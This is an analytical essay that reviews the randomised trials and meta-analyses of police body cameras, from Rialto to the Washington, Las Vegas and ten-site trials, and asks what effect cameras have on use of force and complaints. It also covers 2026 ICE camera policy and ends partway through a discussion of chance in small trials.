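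In Washington, the justification for cameras shifted after the city's own trial. The police chief, Peter Newsham, had expected cameras to change behaviour and said he was surprised when they didn't. The city kept them, and Newsham said their main benefit was the trust that comes from the public knowing that officers are recording, though he acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether cameras increased trust. Harlan Yu of Upturn, a nonprofit that studies technology and society, said the results called into question whether departments should be adopting cameras at all, given the expense. Newsham's position is defensible, but after researchers failed to find the change in behaviour he had expected, he justified the cameras by a benefit they had not tested.

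### Camera policy in 2025 and 2026

The biggest recent expansion in the United States has been at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. In 2022, President Biden ordered federal law enforcement agencies to adopt body cameras. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025, and the rollout at immigration agencies paused the same year. By February 2026, ICE had 3,000 cameras for 13,000 officers, according to NPR's *ICE says it has enough body cameras now*.

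As in 2014, deaths changed the politics of body cameras. Federal immigration officers killed two US citizens in Minneapolis in January 2026. NPR reported that officers there were wearing cameras and that footage of the killing of one of the two, Alex Pretti, contradicted the government's first account. In July, ICE officers without cameras shot and killed one man in Texas and another in Maine. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, then said that every arrest team would include at least one officer with a camera, CBS News reported in *Every ICE arrest team will now have an agent*. In August, ICE's acting director promised cameras for every field officer by the end of the month, and in September the agency said it had enough cameras, though training continued. The department awarded Axon two contracts worth more than $30 million in total.

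Officials justified this spending without claiming that cameras would reduce force. The acting director cited transparency and accountability, according to ABC News' *ICE says it expects to equip every field officer with body cameras* (2026), and the homeland security secretary said the cameras were for the safety of officers and the public. The secretary's safety claim comes closest to a prediction about behaviour, but he gave no figure for it.

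The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the camera programmes at ICE and at Customs and Border Protection. *Federal Law Enforcement*, the report GAO released in October 2026, found that both agencies aimed to improve officer safety, transparency, accountability and public trust, but that neither had set goals or measures to show whether cameras did so. The agencies tracked whether the cameras were available and reliable. One measure GAO suggested was how often investigators used footage when examining a use of force. This would test the cameras' value as evidence, but would not show whether officers used less force.

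GAO also recommended cameras that switch on automatically, for example when an officer turns on emergency lights. ICE rejected the idea because such cameras might record informants or victims, according to ABC News' *ICE rejects suggestion that its officers wear body cameras that automatically activate* (2026). Staff at one ICE office were so unsure of the rules that they had not begun using their cameras even after training. In August 2026 the ACLU, a civil liberties group, called the idea "only a band-aid", arguing that cameras work only if they constrain the power of law enforcement and that many departments don't want that. An ACLU policy analyst had told the New York Times in 2013 that everyone stood to benefit from police cameras.

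Local governments are renewing their contracts for similar reasons. MyNewsLA's *Supervisors Accept Sheriff's Request to Buy Deputy Body Cams* (2026) reports that when a Riverside County supervisor asked what the cameras were for, the undersheriff said they helped hold deputies accountable, expose false statements, provide evidence and translate what people had said. He did not say they had reduced force. The supervisors approved the purchase 5-0.

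Sacramento's council faced more opposition in November 2026, when it conditionally approved a $17.7 million contract with Axon for body cameras, Tasers and surveillance software. *Sacramento’s $17.7M Axon contract buys body cameras, AI video tools* (Wu, 2026) describes dozens of protesters chanting against surveillance outside the chamber. The council required that the city own all footage, that Axon not use it to train AI, and that police not share it with federal authorities by default.

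## What did the larger trials find?

Ariel and Sutherland, who had both worked on the Rialto trial, made the first large attempt to repeat it. They worked with police staff to run ten more trials on the same design and published the results in 2016. Other teams ran trials in London, Las Vegas, Spokane and Washington. The later results were mixed. The ten trials and the Washington trial found no fall in the use of force on average, but the Las Vegas trial found a substantial one.

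### Ten trials on Rialto's design

*Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) combined trials at ten sites in eight police forces, not including Rialto. The trials covered 2,122 officers and about 2.2 million hours worked. As in Rialto, a random draw each week decided which shifts would have cameras. Officers on those shifts had to film throughout and tell people they were on camera, with a few exceptions such as conversations with informants.

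To compare police forces of different sizes, the researchers divided uses of force by arrests, expressed each site's difference between shifts with and without cameras in standard deviations, and averaged the sites. Officers used slightly more force on camera shifts, by 0.021 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.089 to 0.130). Rialto's fall of 0.14 standard deviations lies outside that interval. The comparison is loose because the Rialto analysis divided force by contacts with the public rather than arrests, but an average effect as large as Rialto's is unlikely at these ten sites.

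The raw counts show how much the sites differed.

| Site | Officers | Force, camera shifts | Force, control shifts | Ratio of counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 23 | 25 | 53 | 0.47 |
| D | 22 | 31 | 53 | 0.58 |
| H | 115 | 20 | 34 | 0.59 |
| F | 120 | 363 | 363 | 1.00 |
| A | 546 | 79 | 75 | 1.05 |
| I | 60 | 32 | 28 | 1.14 |
| E | 870 | 111 | 88 | 1.26 |
| C | 111 | 33 | 23 | 1.43 |
| J | 150 | 53 | 26 | 2.04 |
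| K | 105 | 38 | 18 | 2.11 |
| All | 2,122 | 785 | 761 | 1.03 |

Ariel and colleagues wrote that force was lower on camera shifts at three sites and higher at seven. In the raw counts, force was higher on camera shifts at six sites and equal on both kinds of shift at site F, though site F's rates per arrest may have differed. Site F's 120 officers account for 47% of all incidents, perhaps because they recorded milder acts as force than officers elsewhere did.

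Cameras appeared to roughly halve the use of force at site B, as in Rialto, and to roughly double it at sites J and K. The rough formula gives an interval of 0.29 to 0.76 for site B and 1.20 to 3.70 for site K. The most extreme results among ten sites always look more striking than they should, but chance probably doesn't explain all of this spread. The researchers estimated that chance accounted for about half of the variation between sites. But they averaged the sites with a model that assumes the true effect is the same everywhere, which makes the interval around the average too narrow.

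Cameras may have made a difference at some of the ten sites even though the average shows none, but a police chief who expected Rialto's result would have been wrong at most of them. Two of the three sites where force fell, B and D, had only 45 officers between them and appear to be two areas of one police force. The researchers called the increases in force a puzzle, because officers who know they are being filmed have good reason to hold back. They later linked the difference between sites to how much discretion officers used in deciding when to record.

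The article took its title from a second finding, that officers were assaulted more often on camera shifts. They recorded about 25 assaults on themselves per 1,000 arrests on those shifts and 22 on control shifts, a difference of 15%. The increase was statistically significant, at 0.176 on the researchers' standardised scale (interval 0.061 to 0.290). But that result depended on sites B and D, which recorded eight assaults in total, seven of them on camera shifts. Without those sites, the estimate fell to 0.051 (interval −0.066 to 0.169).

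The rough formula gives a ratio of 1.15, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.41, when applied to the totals for all ten sites. Cameras may have led to more assaults, but eight incidents at two tiny sites are weak evidence for the claim in the title. The researchers acknowledged that officers might be more willing to report an assault when they have a recording of it.

### The 93% fall in complaints

A companion paper, *Contagious Accountability* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016), covered complaints at seven sites. Complaints fell 93%, from 1,539 in the year before the trials to an annual rate of 113 during them. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the results, *Body-worn video*, called this reduction "startling".

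In the randomised comparison, by contrast, people filed 27 complaints about camera shifts and 30 about control shifts. The rough formula gives a ratio of 0.90, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.51. This null result, based on 57 complaints, is compatible with cameras cutting complaints by almost half or raising them by half.

Ariel and colleagues attributed the 93% fall to spillover. They conceded that the forces might have changed how they handled complaints, but thought it implausible that all of them had done so just as the trials began.

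Some of the fall in complaints may be an artefact of the baseline figures. The earlier counts may have covered more officers or more duties than the trial shifts did, and the article's description of its measures doesn't rule this out. At two sites, C and K, the earlier count works out at about three complaints per officer per year, while most of the other sites had fewer than one for every two officers. Sites C and K also have exactly the same baseline count, 331, which may be a coincidence or an error.

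One of the seven sites also appears to be Rialto itself. Site G's 54 officers, 988 shifts and fall from 24 complaints to three all match the original trial. Ariel and colleagues described their study as replicating Rialto's findings across seven departments, but only six were new. Leaving Rialto out hardly changes the 93%, because it contributed so few of the complaints.

### How Washington set up its trial

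A law already required Washington's police to equip every officer with a camera by the end of 2016, so the trial could not affect whether the city used them. But the department was going to hand out the cameras gradually, so researchers could choose at random which officers got them first.

Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) started their trial in two of the city's seven police districts in June 2015 and used the early data to work out how long the full trial needed to run (*Supplementary Materials*). In the other districts, they paired officers who were similar in sex, race, length of service, past use of force and area of work, then randomly gave one officer in each pair a camera. In total, 1,189 officers got cameras and 1,035 did not. Officers were meant to stay in the same group throughout, whereas in Rialto every officer had switched between groups.

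The Washington researchers published their analysis plan before they had any outcome data. In Rialto, whether the fall in force counted as significant depended on which of several reasonable methods the researchers used. Publishing a plan in advance removes that choice, or at least lets readers see when researchers depart from the plan. The Washington team also presented its plan to police, public defenders and civil rights groups before anyone knew the results. Two statistical teams then analysed the data independently to catch coding errors.

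Yokum and colleagues also checked whether officers followed their assignments. Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, and those without uploaded about 14, presumably because a few obtained cameras anyway. On 98% of days in 2016, the department averaged at least one video for every call that a camera officer attended. That average can hide some unrecorded calls, but the cameras are unlikely to have been mostly switched off.

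The department defined force fairly broadly. *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2017) quotes the policy, which required officers to report taking someone to the ground or pointing a gun at them, even if nobody was hurt. Minor discomfort from handcuffs did not count.

### How large a fall Washington can rule out

The main analysis covers the 1,922 officers in the seven districts and leaves out special units, whose work is different. It counts incidents over the 212 days after cameras reached each district and converts them to yearly rates. Officers with cameras used force 74 more times per 1,000 officers a year than officers without them, with a standard error of 87. They received 57 more complaints, with a standard error of 41. Neither difference was statistically significant.

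These numbers mean little without the rates in the control group, which the appendix provides. Dividing by those rates gives the percentages below.

| Outcome | Control group, per 1,000 officers a year | Difference with cameras (standard error) | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All uses of force | 807 | +74 (87) | +9% | −12% to +30% |
| Serious uses of force | 36 | +14 (14) | +38% | −38% to +114% |
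| All complaints | 280 | +57 (41) | +20% | −9% to +49% |
| Complaints upheld | 39 | +17 (14) | +44% | −28% to +116% |
| Arrests for assaulting an officer | 1,382 | +72 (146) | +5% | −15% to +26% |

The trial can therefore rule out falls of more than about 12% in force and about 9% in complaints. The percentages are calculated as if the control group's rates were exact, but allowing for uncertainty in those rates moves the two limits by only about a percentage point. A second planned analysis, which adjusted for officers' past records and backgrounds, was even less favourable to cameras, with an interval for the change in force from −4% to +37%.

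The Washington trial rules out an effect there as large as Rialto's halving, but not a modest benefit. Many cities would welcome a 5% fall in force, which would mean about 40 fewer incidents per 1,000 officers a year, but this trial could easily have missed it. Yokum and colleagues called the effects "very small", but the data on complaints are also consistent with an increase of almost 50%.

The evidence has a larger gap on serious force, such as shootings, neck restraints and blows to the head, which created much of the public demand for cameras. These incidents were so rare that the trial could not rule out that cameras reduced them by more than a third, or doubled them. Its finding about force applies mainly to takedowns, pointed guns and other less serious incidents.

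Even for all uses of force combined, the interval is wider than the number of incidents would suggest. The published rates imply that officers in the main analysis used force roughly 900 times, compared with 25 times in Rialto. The rough formula would give an interval about two-thirds as wide, probably because it doesn't allow for some officers using force much more often than others.

Cameras did not detectably change other outcomes either, including arrests for disorderly conduct, traffic tickets and officers' injuries. The researchers also found small, statistically insignificant effects in each of the seven districts. That makes it less likely that a large benefit in one part of the city cancelled out harm in another, as may have happened across the ten sites.

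The Washington trial also shows why a control group matters when measuring complaints. In June 2016, partway through the trial, a new law sent all complaints about the city's police directly to the independent complaints office. A before-after comparison would have mixed up the effects of the law and the cameras, but the law applied equally to both groups in the trial.

### Las Vegas found less force and fewer complaints

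Three weeks before the Washington results came out, Braga, Coldren and colleagues (2017) reported in *The Benefits of Body-Worn Cameras* that cameras had worked in Las Vegas. They recruited 416 volunteers from the city's patrol officers, gave cameras to 218 at random and followed each officer for a year. Most officers had few incidents or none, so the researchers compared the share of officers with at least one.

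| Share of officers with at least one | Group | Year before | Trial year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-of-force report | Cameras | 31.2% | 19.7% |
| Use-of-force report | No cameras | 26.3% | 27.3% |
| Complaint | Cameras | 54.6% | 38.1% |
| Complaint | No cameras | 48.0% | 45.5% |

Braga and colleagues compared the change in each group and found that cameras reduced the share of officers with a force report by 12.5 percentage points and the share with a complaint by 14.0 points. Both results were only just statistically significant, with confidence intervals running from about half a point to 24 points for force and 27 points for complaints.

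The camera group started worse on both measures. Because officers were assigned at random, some of that gap was probably bad luck in the year before the trial, and the camera officers' numbers would have improved somewhat even without cameras. Comparing the two groups only during the trial year avoids this problem. In that year, the share of officers with a force report was 28% lower in the camera group (ratio 0.72, interval 0.51 to 1.03), and the share with a complaint was 16% lower (ratio 0.84, interval 0.67 to 1.05).

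The simpler comparison still favours cameras, but the effects are smaller and neither is quite statistically significant. If the camera officers were more prone to using force and drawing complaints, this comparison understates the benefit. The true effect is probably between the two analyses' estimates.

There are reasons to take the Las Vegas result seriously. Control officers encountered the cameras on about 19% of their calls, which should have made the two groups look more alike. Officers who volunteered had complaint records similar to those of officers who did not. The effect also appeared even though officers at first switched their cameras on only about half the time they should have, and later at least three-quarters of the time.

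The Las Vegas and Washington trials could also both be sound, despite their seemingly contradictory results. A fall in force of up to about 10% would fit the Washington trial and the simpler Las Vegas comparison. The results can be compared only roughly, because one trial measured how often officers used force and the other measured how many officers used it at all.

The Las Vegas trial also found a possible drawback. Officers with cameras made 5.2% more arrests and issued 6.8% more citations than the control officers, after allowing for earlier differences between the groups. This fits the worry that cameras make officers less lenient. Braga, Sousa and colleagues (2018), in *The Effects of Body-Worn Cameras on Police Activity and Police-Citizen Encounters*, suggested that departments weigh public concern about increased enforcement against the reductions in force and complaints.

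The same evaluation estimated that footage saved more than $6,200 worth of officers' time on an average complaint investigation. Departments could value that saving even if cameras did not improve anyone's behaviour.

### London and Spokane

The London trial, reported in *Police, Camera, Evidence* (Grossmith, Owens and colleagues, 2015), randomised whole teams. It compared 19 emergency response teams that had cameras (814 officers) with 29 that did not (1,246 officers). Randomising by team should reduce contact between officers with cameras and officers without them, but it also makes the results less statistically precise, because officers on the same team tend to resemble each other.

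The trial's main outcomes included complaints but not force. Total complaints did not fall significantly, but the researchers led their summary with a fall in allegations, especially of oppressive behaviour. One complaint can contain several allegations, so a single complainant can count several times. The researchers also analysed complaints by type, using simple tests that don't account for similarities between officers on the same team. The fall in allegations is a reason to look again at serious complaints, but it is weaker evidence than a fall in the outcome the trial set out to measure would have been.

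The trial also had trouble delivering the cameras. Only 649 officers received one, and 26% of those recorded fewer than five clips a month. The rollout took more than six months, which left less time to count complaints. The two groups received 261 complaints in total, enough to reveal a large effect but not a modest one. In May 2015, months before the evaluation came out, the mayor and the head of the Metropolitan Police announced plans to buy about 20,000 cameras.

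The Spokane trial in Washington state was much smaller. White, Gaub and Todak, in *Exploring the Potential for Body-Worn Cameras to Reduce Violence in Police–Citizen Encounters*, followed 82 officers who got cameras in May 2015 and 67 who got them six months later. Twelve officers did not stay in their randomly assigned group, mostly because they had worn cameras in an earlier pilot and asked to keep them.

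During the six months when only one group had cameras, each group used force 33 times. Officers with cameras received two complaints, and those without them received eight. None of the differences was significant. But the researchers calculated that their trial had only a 28% chance of detecting an effect on force and a 7% chance of detecting one on complaints, so its null result provides almost no evidence about whether cameras work.

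Small numbers can easily mislead. When the second group then got cameras, its uses of force fell from 33 to 16 over the following six months. Someone who looked only at that group would have seen a result like Rialto's. Over the same six months, the first group's uses of force rose from 33 to 42, although its officers still had their cameras. White and colleagues thought the declines might matter in practice even though they weren't statistically significant. Spokane's police leaders were pleased with the results and unconcerned about significance.

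### Who ran the trials

| Study | Size | What chance decided | Who ran it | Force | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-trial study and companion paper | 2,122 officers for force, 1,847 for complaints | Which shifts had cameras | Academic researchers and police staff | No average change, large differences between sites | No detectable difference between shifts, but 93% below the year before |
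| Washington | 2,224 officers | Which officers got cameras | City research team, a police employee and a Yale academic | No detectable change, falls above 12% ruled out | No detectable change, falls above 9% ruled out |
| London | 2,060 officers in 48 teams | Which teams got cameras | College of Policing and the mayor's policing office | Not a main outcome | No significant change in total, fewer allegations |
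| Las Vegas | 416 volunteers | Which officers got cameras | Outside researchers | Fewer officers with a report | Fewer officers with a complaint |
| Spokane | 149 officers | Which officers got cameras first | University researchers | No significant change, very low power | No significant change, very low power |

The table omits randomised trials in Milwaukee, Boston, Phoenix, New York and Western Australia. The studies also differ greatly in how much information they contain, so counting the rows would be a poor way to decide whether cameras work.

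Six of the ten-trial study's eight authors worked for police forces, and Ariel and colleagues report that a Cambridge graduate student who also worked for the police managed each site in the complaints study. One co-author, Darren Henstock of West Midlands Police, wrote his master's thesis on a camera trial in that force, *Testing the Effects of Body Worn Video on Police Use of Force* (Henstock, 2015), which names Ariel as his supervisor. The Rialto trial had much the same arrangement, but the ten-trial study found that cameras did not reduce police use of force on average, and the researchers published this result under a title that warned of harm to officers.

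The Las Vegas trial, which had the most favourable result of the later trials, had outside evaluators. CNA, a nonprofit research organisation, published the study, and the US Justice Department paid for it.

Of the three researchers who reported Washington's null result, Ravishankar worked for the police, Yokum worked for the city government's research team, The Lab @ DC, and only Coppock came from outside. The police department carried out the trial itself, and a private foundation helped fund the research. The city had already committed to buying the cameras, so its employees had an obvious reason to hope they worked. They had also told the public in advance exactly how they would judge the cameras.

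## What does the evidence show when it is put together?

By 2019, supporters of police body cameras could cite results from Las Vegas, and sceptics could cite results from Washington. Lum and colleagues tried to settle the matter by gathering every study they could find that compared behaviour with and without the cameras. They screened 549 abstracts, asked 82 researchers about studies they might have missed, and included 30 studies completed by September 2019. Twenty were randomised trials, and the other ten had a comparison group or, in a few cases, at least two years of figures from both before and after the cameras arrived.

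The reviewers excluded simple before-after comparisons, so their averages leave out Rialto's 88% fall in complaints and the 93% fall across seven sites. Where a study had earlier figures for both groups, they compared the two groups' changes, as in the Phoenix calculation. Otherwise they used the plain rate ratio. They counted the ten trials by Ariel and colleagues as separate studies, which supply 10 of the 26 results on force.

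### The average effect on force

On average, officers with cameras used force 6.8% less than officers without them, with a 95% confidence interval from a 19.5% fall to a 7.9% rise. Lum and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to say that cameras reduce force.

This result does not show that cameras have no effect. The interval includes a 15% fall, which would mean 150 fewer incidents a year in a city whose officers use force 1,000 times a year. It also includes a small increase. It rules out an average fall of much more than 20%, and Rialto's halving is far outside it. The evidence therefore contradicts the claim that made cameras famous, that departments in general could expect a large fall in force.

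The true average may be somewhat better than 6.8%. The reviewers thought that in every study of force, wearing a camera might have led officers to report more of the force they used. They also judged that cameras had probably influenced the comparison group too in 24 of the 30 studies. Either problem would tend to hide a benefit, though nobody knows how large. Unpublished failures would make cameras look better than they are, but the reviewers found little sign of them. A standard check suggested that two unfavourable results on force might be missing, and filling them in shrank the estimate only slightly.

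Police use of force fell by 8.1% on average in the randomised trials and by 3.1% in the studies with weaker designs, so the weaker designs do not appear to have exaggerated the cameras' benefit. The two estimates are too imprecise to show whether the effects differ.

The average depends more on the ten anonymous sites. Ariel and colleagues did not publish where or when each trial took place, and they published little about how each police force used its cameras, so the reviewers repeated the analysis without those sites. The estimated fall in use of force grew to 12.8% (interval −27.1% to +4.4%). Someone who distrusts the anonymous sites can be more hopeful about cameras, but leaving them out discards half of the review's randomised trials, and the interval still includes no change.

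Leaving them out also strengthens the evidence for the warning in the ten-trial article's title, that cameras lead to more assaults on officers. All 15 results on assaults and resistance averaged a 15.9% increase (interval −4.9% to +41.3%). The five from other teams averaged 34.2%, with an interval that barely includes zero (−0.1% to +80.1%). Fuller reporting may explain the increase, but this possible harm has at least about as much statistical support as the hoped-for fall in force.

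The Rialto trial in California still tends to come first when people describe the evidence. In *Do body cameras change police behaviour?*, Cain (2026) discussed a promise by police in New South Wales, Australia, to make officers record whenever they use force or any other police power. He began with the trial's finding that officers were significantly less likely to use force when they wore cameras, then said that replications had been mixed. He did not give the average effect across the trials, which would have told readers much more about what to expect.

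### What one more department could expect

The results a police chief can expect from cameras in one city depend on how much their effect varies from place to place. If cameras had the same effect everywhere, the review's measure of how much the use-of-force results varied between studies would have been about 25. It was 83, so chance alone is a very poor explanation for the differences.

Lum and colleagues estimated that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.303 on the logarithmic scale. They did not turn this into a prediction interval, but their figures are enough to do so. The average ratio is 0.932, whose logarithm is −0.070, and the width of the confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.075. A forecast for a new department has to allow for both the variation between places and the uncertainty in the average:

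√(0.303² + 0.075²) ≈ 0.312

−0.070 ± 1.96 × 0.312 = −0.682 to 0.541

Converting back from logarithms gives ratios from 0.51 to 1.72, so a new department should expect between 49% less force and 72% more. A slightly stricter formula, which accounts for there being only 26 results, widens the range to between 51% less and 77% more.

If the effects follow a bell curve, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance that police in another department would use more force with cameras than without them, a 30% chance that force would fall by at least a fifth, and a 2.5% chance that it would fall by at least half.

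These odds depend on the assumption that the departments in the studies are typical, though a department that agrees to a trial may be better run than most. The standard deviation partly reflects differences in what departments record as force and in how researchers ran the studies, so the effect of the cameras themselves may vary less than the range suggests.

The spread also bears on Rialto, where the estimated fall of 52% came from only 25 incidents and so should move towards the average of the other places. Weighting the estimate and that average by their precision, as is usual, gives a best guess of about a 26% fall, with a range from a 54% fall to a 20% rise. The cameras may well have worked in Rialto, though probably about half as well as the original estimate suggested.

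### Did the effects shrink over time?

The record can look like one of decline, with large benefits in early trials and progressively smaller ones in later trials. Lum and colleagues tested this by checking whether results depended on the year in which a department first used cameras. For force, the logarithm of the ratio comparing use with and without cameras rose by 0.096 with each later year, an increase of about 10% in the ratio itself. Over four years, that slope would turn a 30% fall in force into a 3% rise.

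The slope is in the direction we would expect if the effect declined over time, but it is not statistically significant (p = 0.116). Its confidence interval runs from a ratio that falls by 2% a year to one that rises by 24%. The reviewers knew the year of adoption for only 20 studies, which did not include the ten anonymous sites, so the calculation used at most 16 results on force. With so few results, Rialto alone could account for part of the slope. Complaints show almost no trend (−0.006 a year).

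Most later results were less impressive than Rialto's, but the cameras' effect need not have declined over time. More ordinary results usually follow a striking one even if the true effect never changes.

The researchers behind Rialto did not keep finding unusually large benefits either. University of Cambridge researchers, always including Ariel, produced 14 of the 30 studies. Use of force fell by an average of 6.3% in their studies, compared with 0.5% in those by Arizona State University researchers and 10.4% in the rest. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.916). Complaints fell by an average of 9.6% in the Cambridge studies and 23.5% in those by teams outside both universities, again with no significant difference. This analysis compares universities, so it can't show whether results differ when a police department's own staff help run a study.

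### The smaller fall in complaints

Of the early benefits reported for body cameras, the combined evidence supports only the drop in complaints. Across 22 results, officers with cameras received 16.6% fewer complaints than officers without them, with an interval from 30.0% fewer to 0.7% fewer.

That finding is fragile by itself. The interval barely excludes zero, and complaints were one of 12 outcomes the reviewers tested. When they filled in three unfavourable results that might be missing, the fall in complaints shrank to 13.8%.

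The best support for the earlier estimate came from a later trial in New York. The trial, the largest so far, covered 3,889 officers in 40 police precincts and randomly assigned which precincts got cameras. Complaints fell by 21.1%. In *Body-Worn Cameras in Policing*, Williams, Weil and colleagues (2021) added this result to the Campbell data and found an average fall of 16.9%, with an interval more clearly below zero (−28.2% to −3.8%). New data that agree with an earlier estimate support it much more than another analysis of the old data would.

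The effect on complaints also varies less from place to place than the effect on force, and the variation is small enough that chance could explain it. The same calculation as before gives a new department a range of 46% fewer complaints to 28% more, with about an 80% chance of some fall. A chief could reasonably plan on a modest fall of perhaps one complaint in six, much smaller than the 88% fall in Rialto or the 65% fall in Mesa. It remains unclear why complaints fall.

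### A larger estimate for force

Williams and colleagues also updated the average effect on use of force. They found a fall of 9.6%, about 40% larger than the Campbell figure, with an interval from −21.3% to +3.8%. The result is still not statistically significant, but they argued that cities should not wait for one that is.

Scientists usually demand strong evidence before they accept that something works, to avoid false alarms. Williams and colleagues pointed out that in policy this standard favours whatever a department already does. They proposed weighing the expected benefits against the costs and estimated that cameras return $4.95 for every dollar spent, with a defensible range from $0.95 to $26.51. Most of the benefit comes from the reduction in force.

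This is a good argument. A city can buy cameras without being 95% sure that they work, just as it insures its buildings without being 95% sure that they will burn down. But the argument requires an unbiased best guess of the cameras' effect, and here that guess depends almost entirely on the 9.6% fall.

They also overstated how certain that figure is by writing that there is a 1 in 7 chance that cameras have no effect on force. Their p-value of 0.152 means that if cameras had no effect, chance would produce an average at least this far from zero about 1 time in 7. It doesn't give the probability that cameras have no effect, which also depends on how plausible an effect was to begin with.

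The larger problem is that the extra 2.8 percentage points came from two estimates in a 2020 paper by the economist Taeho Kim, neither of them from a randomised trial. One was a 41% fall in killings by police across the country, and the other was a 42% fall in force that caused injury in New Jersey. The extra points can't have come from the New York trial, where force rose by 1.9% (interval −26% to +40%).

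Adding these changed what the average measures. Lum and colleagues had taken the broadest measure of force that each study offered. For New Jersey that would have been all recorded force, which fell by 20%. Williams and colleagues used injuries instead because officers have less room to leave an injury out of their reports. The reason is sensible, but the choice put the larger of the two New Jersey figures into the average. They also checked their result using only the randomised trials from the Campbell data, and got a fall of 11.5%. But they kept both of Kim's estimates in, so we can learn little from this check about what randomised evidence alone would show.

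### Cameras and killings by police

Kim's study, which used data from 2,380 police departments, is worth considering separately from that average because it covers killings by police. These are too rare for even a trial as large as Washington's to detect a change.

Kim compared departments that started using cameras at slightly different times and looked for a change when the cameras came into use. The design relies on the delay between a department's decision to buy cameras and their use by officers. Whatever prompted the decision, such as a scandal or a new chief, had usually happened months earlier, so it should not produce a sudden change when the cameras came into use. But a department might retrain its officers or rewrite its rules on force at the same time, and the estimated effect of the cameras would then include the effect of those changes.

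The estimated 41% fall was also imprecise, with an interval from 2% to 76%, so the data fit anything from almost no change to the prevention of about three killings in four. The Council on Criminal Justice, a US policy organisation, presented Kim's national and New Jersey figures alongside the New York trial, which had found no reduction in force. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Kim's largest falls were in killings and injuries, while the trial counted uses of force in general. The 20% fall in New Jersey was in a measure closer to the trial's, but the trial's interval was wide enough to include a fall of that size.

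Kim's conclusion has since narrowed. The 2020 abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are body cameras effective for constraining police after all?* (2020), reported a 43% nationwide fall in killings. The journal version, *Facilitating police reform* (Kim, 2025), analysed 593 agencies and found the falls concentrated in regions that previously had more killings and in agencies with stricter rules on when to record, with no measurable change elsewhere. Its abstract gives no nationwide percentage.

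That claim is more believable than the first one, and it matters for the average that Williams and colleagues calculated, since they used the earlier nationwide estimate. But where police seldom kill anyone, a real fall in killings would be very hard to detect, so "no measurable change" in those regions is weak evidence that cameras do nothing there.

### Reviews and large studies from 2025

A newer review from the American Institutes for Research, a nonprofit research organisation, covered any reform meant to reduce police use of force in the United States, including training and federal oversight (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025, *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*). Ten of its 18 studies were about cameras. Force was 11% lower with the reforms and complaints were 18% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

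The closest figure to an estimate for cameras alone was an average over 13 studies of policies, including the ten on cameras. Police use of force and complaints, taken together, were about 16% lower on average, with an interval from a 32% reduction to a 4% increase.

| Analysis | Use of force | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Lum and colleagues, 30 studies | −6.8% (−19.5 to +7.9) | −16.6% (−30.0 to −0.7) |
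| The same, without the ten anonymous sites | −12.8% (−27.1 to +4.4) | −18.4% (−32.7 to −1.0) |
| Williams and colleagues, with New York and Kim added | −9.6% (−21.3 to +3.8) | −16.9% (−28.2 to −3.8) |
| Jefferys and colleagues, all kinds of reform | −11% (−25 to +5) | −18% (−39 to +12) |

The rows agree closely, but mostly because they share studies. The 2020 and 2025 reviews both include Rialto, Las Vegas, Orlando and Boston, so the 2025 review is only partly new evidence on cameras.

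Jefferys and colleagues published a prediction interval for force, from a 35% fall to a 22% rise. This looks more reassuring than the range calculated from the Campbell review, but it seems to leave out variation between results from the same study, which they found to be the larger source. Including it would widen the interval to between roughly a 56% fall and a 79% rise.

Force and complaints fell by 31% in the two studies whose officers had volunteered, the Las Vegas and Orlando camera trials, and by an average of 8% in studies where taking part was compulsory. The difference was not statistically significant, and two studies are too few to draw a conclusion from.

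Other recent work suggests that averages can hide differences between groups of citizens. Headley, Baker and Kang (2025), in *Body‐worn cameras, police arrests, and bureaucratic discretion*, followed 697 local police agencies from 2008 to 2019. Arrests of Black people fell by about 5.5% after agencies adopted cameras, while arrests of white people did not change significantly. The Campbell review had found no clear effect on total arrests, where a change of this size in one group could easily go unnoticed.

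### Large effects in some places

It is still possible that cameras greatly reduce force in certain places. The best evidence is a recent randomised trial in Brazil by Barbosa and colleagues, which found 61.2% less force with cameras, a larger fall than Rialto's. None of the averages above include this trial, because the Campbell search ended in 2019, Williams and colleagues added only two papers, and the 2025 review covered only the United States.

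A fall of 61.2% is outside the range that the Campbell figures give for a new department. Brazil may differ from the mostly American and British places in that review. The estimate may also be partly luck, since the most favourable of several dozen results is usually too high. Rialto is a reason to want a second Brazilian trial before relying on the exact size of the fall.

The evidence on killings is consistent with cameras having large effects where police violence is common. *Body Worn Cameras and Racial Disparities in Police Violence* (2025) studied a rollout in which police units got cameras at different times, where police had been killing people at a high rate. Killings fell significantly after the cameras arrived, and the result held up when the researchers checked for spillover between units. They noted that their findings resembled Kim's.

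This pattern is to be expected, because cameras can prevent only violence that would otherwise happen. But researchers mostly noticed it after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test. The obvious test would be to run trials in departments chosen in advance because their officers use a lot of force, with a published prediction of how far the use of force should fall.

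## Why did the later results differ from the first?

Rialto's officers used force about 52% less on camera shifts, while the Campbell review, by Lum and colleagues, found an average fall of about 7%. Complaints fell by 88% in Rialto and by about 17% in the review. The gaps for force and complaints have different causes, and some of the explanations researchers have offered fit only one gap.

### What chance can do with 25 incidents

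Suppose cameras had no effect in Rialto, so that the year's 25 uses of force split about evenly between camera shifts and control shifts. The rough formula then gives a standard error for the logarithm of the ratio:

√(1/12.5 + 1/12.5) = 0.4

A result counts as statistically significant if the logarithm of the ratio is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is 0.784 here. That corresponds to a ratio of 0.46, so in a trial this small, only a fall of about 54% or more would be significant. The incidents would have to split at least as unevenly as 7 to 18, and Rialto's split of 8 to 17 fell just short.

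Suppose cameras really reduce force by 10%. In a trial with 25 incidents, a measured fall must be at least 54% to be statistically significant, which is more than five times the true reduction. About one such trial in 22 would show a significant fall and about one in 75 a significant rise, so more than a fifth of the significant results would be in the wrong direction.

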